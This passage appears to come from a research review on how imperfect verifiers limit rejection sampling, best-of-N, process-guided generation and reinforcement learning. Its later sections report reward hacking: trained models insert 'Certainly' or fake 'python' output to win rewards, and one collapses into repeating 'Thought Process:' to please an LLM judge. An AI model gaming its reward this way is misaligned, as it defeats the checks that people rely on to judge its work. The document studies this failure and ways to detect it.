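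Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small budgets is generally of very little use for predicting the level that accuracy approaches as the budget grows. Suppose a tester has measured the accuracy of rejection sampling at every budget up to some size, and it is still rising. Even if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy could stop improving or rise toward 100%. Without concavity, it could even fall to zero. This can happen if a few invalid attempts get the very highest scores, because a larger search is more likely to find one.

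They also prove that, for a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of attempts. In the example, the strict verifier reaches 68% accuracy with an average of 4.5 attempts, while best-of-N reaches 61% with eight. The advantage shrinks as the average number of attempts grows.

The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, a set of competition problems. The verifiers reasoned about each solution before marking it from 0 to 10. They usually did this five times, and the average mark was the solution's score. For each of a few questions, the researchers collected 1,000 scored solutions, estimated the ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both procedures. The predictions closely matched the simulated results, but the same solutions supplied both the curves and those results, so the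 match confirms the mathematics more than it shows an ability to forecast.

On one GSM8K question, best-of-N was almost equally accurate with different verifiers for up to three attempts, but accuracy diverged with more attempts. On the full sets, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B served as verifiers. Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at small budgets, but the difference vanished at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave equal results at small budgets, but their results diverged as the budget grew. The labels came from final answers, so the highest achievable accuracy may be lower if the reasoning must also be valid.

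### Wrong programs that pass their tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same limit in programming, where the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. A program passes if it gives the expected output on a few chosen inputs. For each problem in two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, they had models write programs until one passed the original tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

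Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several models, that share was so large that no number of attempts could match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that verifiers catch a weak model's errors more easily, because the two studies measure different things. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. The second share also depends on q, the base rate here. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs. That may be true, but a lower q would produce the same pattern on its own.

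They also calculated the best limit on attempts when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at all. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the risk grew more slowly and the best limit at low penalties was much higher.

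A limit on attempts helps because problems differ in difficulty, even though each new attempt at the same problem is as good as the last. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a q of 0.5, and half are hard, with a q of 0.02, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. If the first attempt at a problem passes, the probability that it is correct is 86%. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the probability is only 29%, because the problem is almost certainly a hard one. The number of attempts before the first pass is therefore worth recording along with the solution.

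If a wrong solution does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the selected solution is worth using only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). When c is 4, that threshold is 80%. With a verifier whose slope is 5, that chance can't reach 80% on a problem where q is 0.3, so the user should leave the problem unanswered or send it to a person.

The experiments used tests written by people, which the researchers assumed never reject a correct program. Tests or verdicts from a language model can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. The models in the experiments are also old. A stronger generator has a higher q on the same problems, but people tend to give stronger generators harder problems.

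### Errors that build up step by step

A process verifier can also guide a solution while the model is writing it, by scoring partial solutions and steering the model toward next steps with high scores. This can save a lot of computation, because the model doesn't have to finish every attempt that has already gone wrong. But it also relies on the verifier's scores many times in a single solution.

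Suppose 5% of a model's proposed steps are invalid, and a step verifier accepts every valid step and catches 80% of the invalid ones. About 1% of the accepted steps are then invalid. A ten-step solution built from accepted steps has a 90% chance of being valid throughout, and a fifty-step solution has a 59% chance.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can build up even when the verifier rejects every bad step. For tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, the ideal score for a partial solution is the chance that the model will complete it correctly. If the model samples each step in proportion to the step's original probability times the score of the resulting partial solution, its solutions follow exactly the same distribution as if it had sampled complete solutions and kept only the correct ones.

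In the first example, the model writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and any string without a *c* is correct. The verifier's scores are ideal, except that it slightly overrates every partial string ending in *a*. If it overrates them by a factor of 1.1, the model chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about 2.4 extra *a*'s, well within the normal variation of 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, when the normal variation is only 50. Every string is still correct, but the model almost never writes strings with a typical mix of letters. In mathematics, a bias like this could lead a model to neglect whole approaches to a problem.

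In the second example, the scores are accurate but arrive one step late. The verifier gives the same score to every possible next step, so the model writes as if it had no verifier. One step later, the score shows whether the previous step was good, but a model that only moves forward can't go back and change that step.

Their method, VGB, lets the model undo steps by treating writing as a random walk through a tree of partial solutions. Half the time the walk stays where it is, and otherwise it adds a step or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the model's probability of that step times the verifier's score for the longer solution. The weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current solution. With the delayed verifier, a bad step lowers the scores of everything that could follow it, so the walk becomes more likely to delete that step.

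Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method removes the bias from errors in the intermediate scores, provided that those scores are always within a fixed factor of the ideal ones and that the finished solution can be checked exactly. For a solution with H steps, the number of moves is roughly proportional to H³ in the basic version and about H² in a modified one. Sampling complete solutions without guidance can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with H.

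Backtracking doesn't correct a faulty final check. The walk samples from whatever the final check accepts, including invalid solutions, as rejection sampling does, so the accuracy formula for rejection sampling still applies, with the TPR and FPR of the final check. The researchers also prove a weaker guarantee for cases without an exact final check. It ensures that most good solutions have a reasonable chance of appearing, so the user has to select among several.

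The experiments are small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. Ideally, the distribution of their lengths would match that of correct test cases sampled without guidance. The error in the lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without it, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct outputs was about 37% in both cases. Backtracking usually needed more computation. It has not yet been shown to help with long mathematical proofs, where the final check is usually the weak part.

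### When the verifier provides the reward

Reinforcement learning also selects among attempts, but the selection changes the model that makes the next attempts. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. On average, a valid attempt's reward exceeds an invalid one's by J, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If the verifier's errors are random, the sign of J therefore determines whether training favors valid or invalid attempts.

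Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while randomly reversing some of the verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with unaltered verdicts. With a J of 0.7, it solved 18.6%. With a J of zero, it hardly improved, solving 13.4%, and with a J of −0.1 it fell to 0.2%. False acceptances did more harm than false rejections. With a J of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% if all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% if all were false acceptances.

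According to their theory, a verifier's random errors only slow learning as long as J is positive, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. Their training runs were too short to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that on GSM8K the accuracy gap persisted even when two small models made many more attempts per problem.

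The prediction also depends on the verifier's errors varying from one check to the next. If its verdicts on an invalid argument vary at random, that argument gets a lower average reward than a valid one, and training gradually removes it. An invalid argument that the verifier accepts every time gets the same reward as a valid one. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for a verifier whose verdict on each answer is fixed. As the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best model for the reward becomes the one that rejection sampling would produce, with the same share of invalid arguments.

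In practice, the outcome can be much worse, because training can make a rewarded error more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using verifiers with errors they had designed. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, which is easy to check exactly. The models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems before training. The table shows the percentage they solved afterwards, according to the exact check.

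| Errors in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

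Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, but accepting near misses did far more. Of these errors, accepting near misses is probably the most similar to overlooking a small gap in a proof. The models quickly learned to get close to the right answer, and by about step 50 nearly every response was rewarded. Right and wrong answers then received the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

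The last two rows differ because of what the models learned along with the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct working, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

An error rate measured before training would not have predicted these results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved their range and lowered the initial false positive rate, but the results got worse. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally.

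These errors were artificial, and natural ones are sometimes harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with programming tests that accept some wrong programs. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The model didn't learn to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests.

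Language models used as verifiers seem to be easier to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept it. In another study, a model learned to get higher rewards from a verifier that scores individual steps, but 43% of the gain vanished when the researchers reworded its responses, so much of what it had learned was a style of writing.

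These experiments give good reason to expect a model's proofs to become less valid during training when the verifier keeps making the same mistake, such as accepting proofs that skip an awkward case or assert a difficult lemma without proving it. None of them measured whether this happens. The risk is greatest when the reward depends only on the final answer, because every invalid argument that reaches the right answer then earns full reward.

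*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. Egashira and colleagues also used the exact check for some of the training steps. Using it every ten steps rescued most of the stalled runs, but the "python" runs needed it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct working. For proofs in ordinary prose, the closest substitute for an exact check is an expert, so using one at every second training step would be very expensive.
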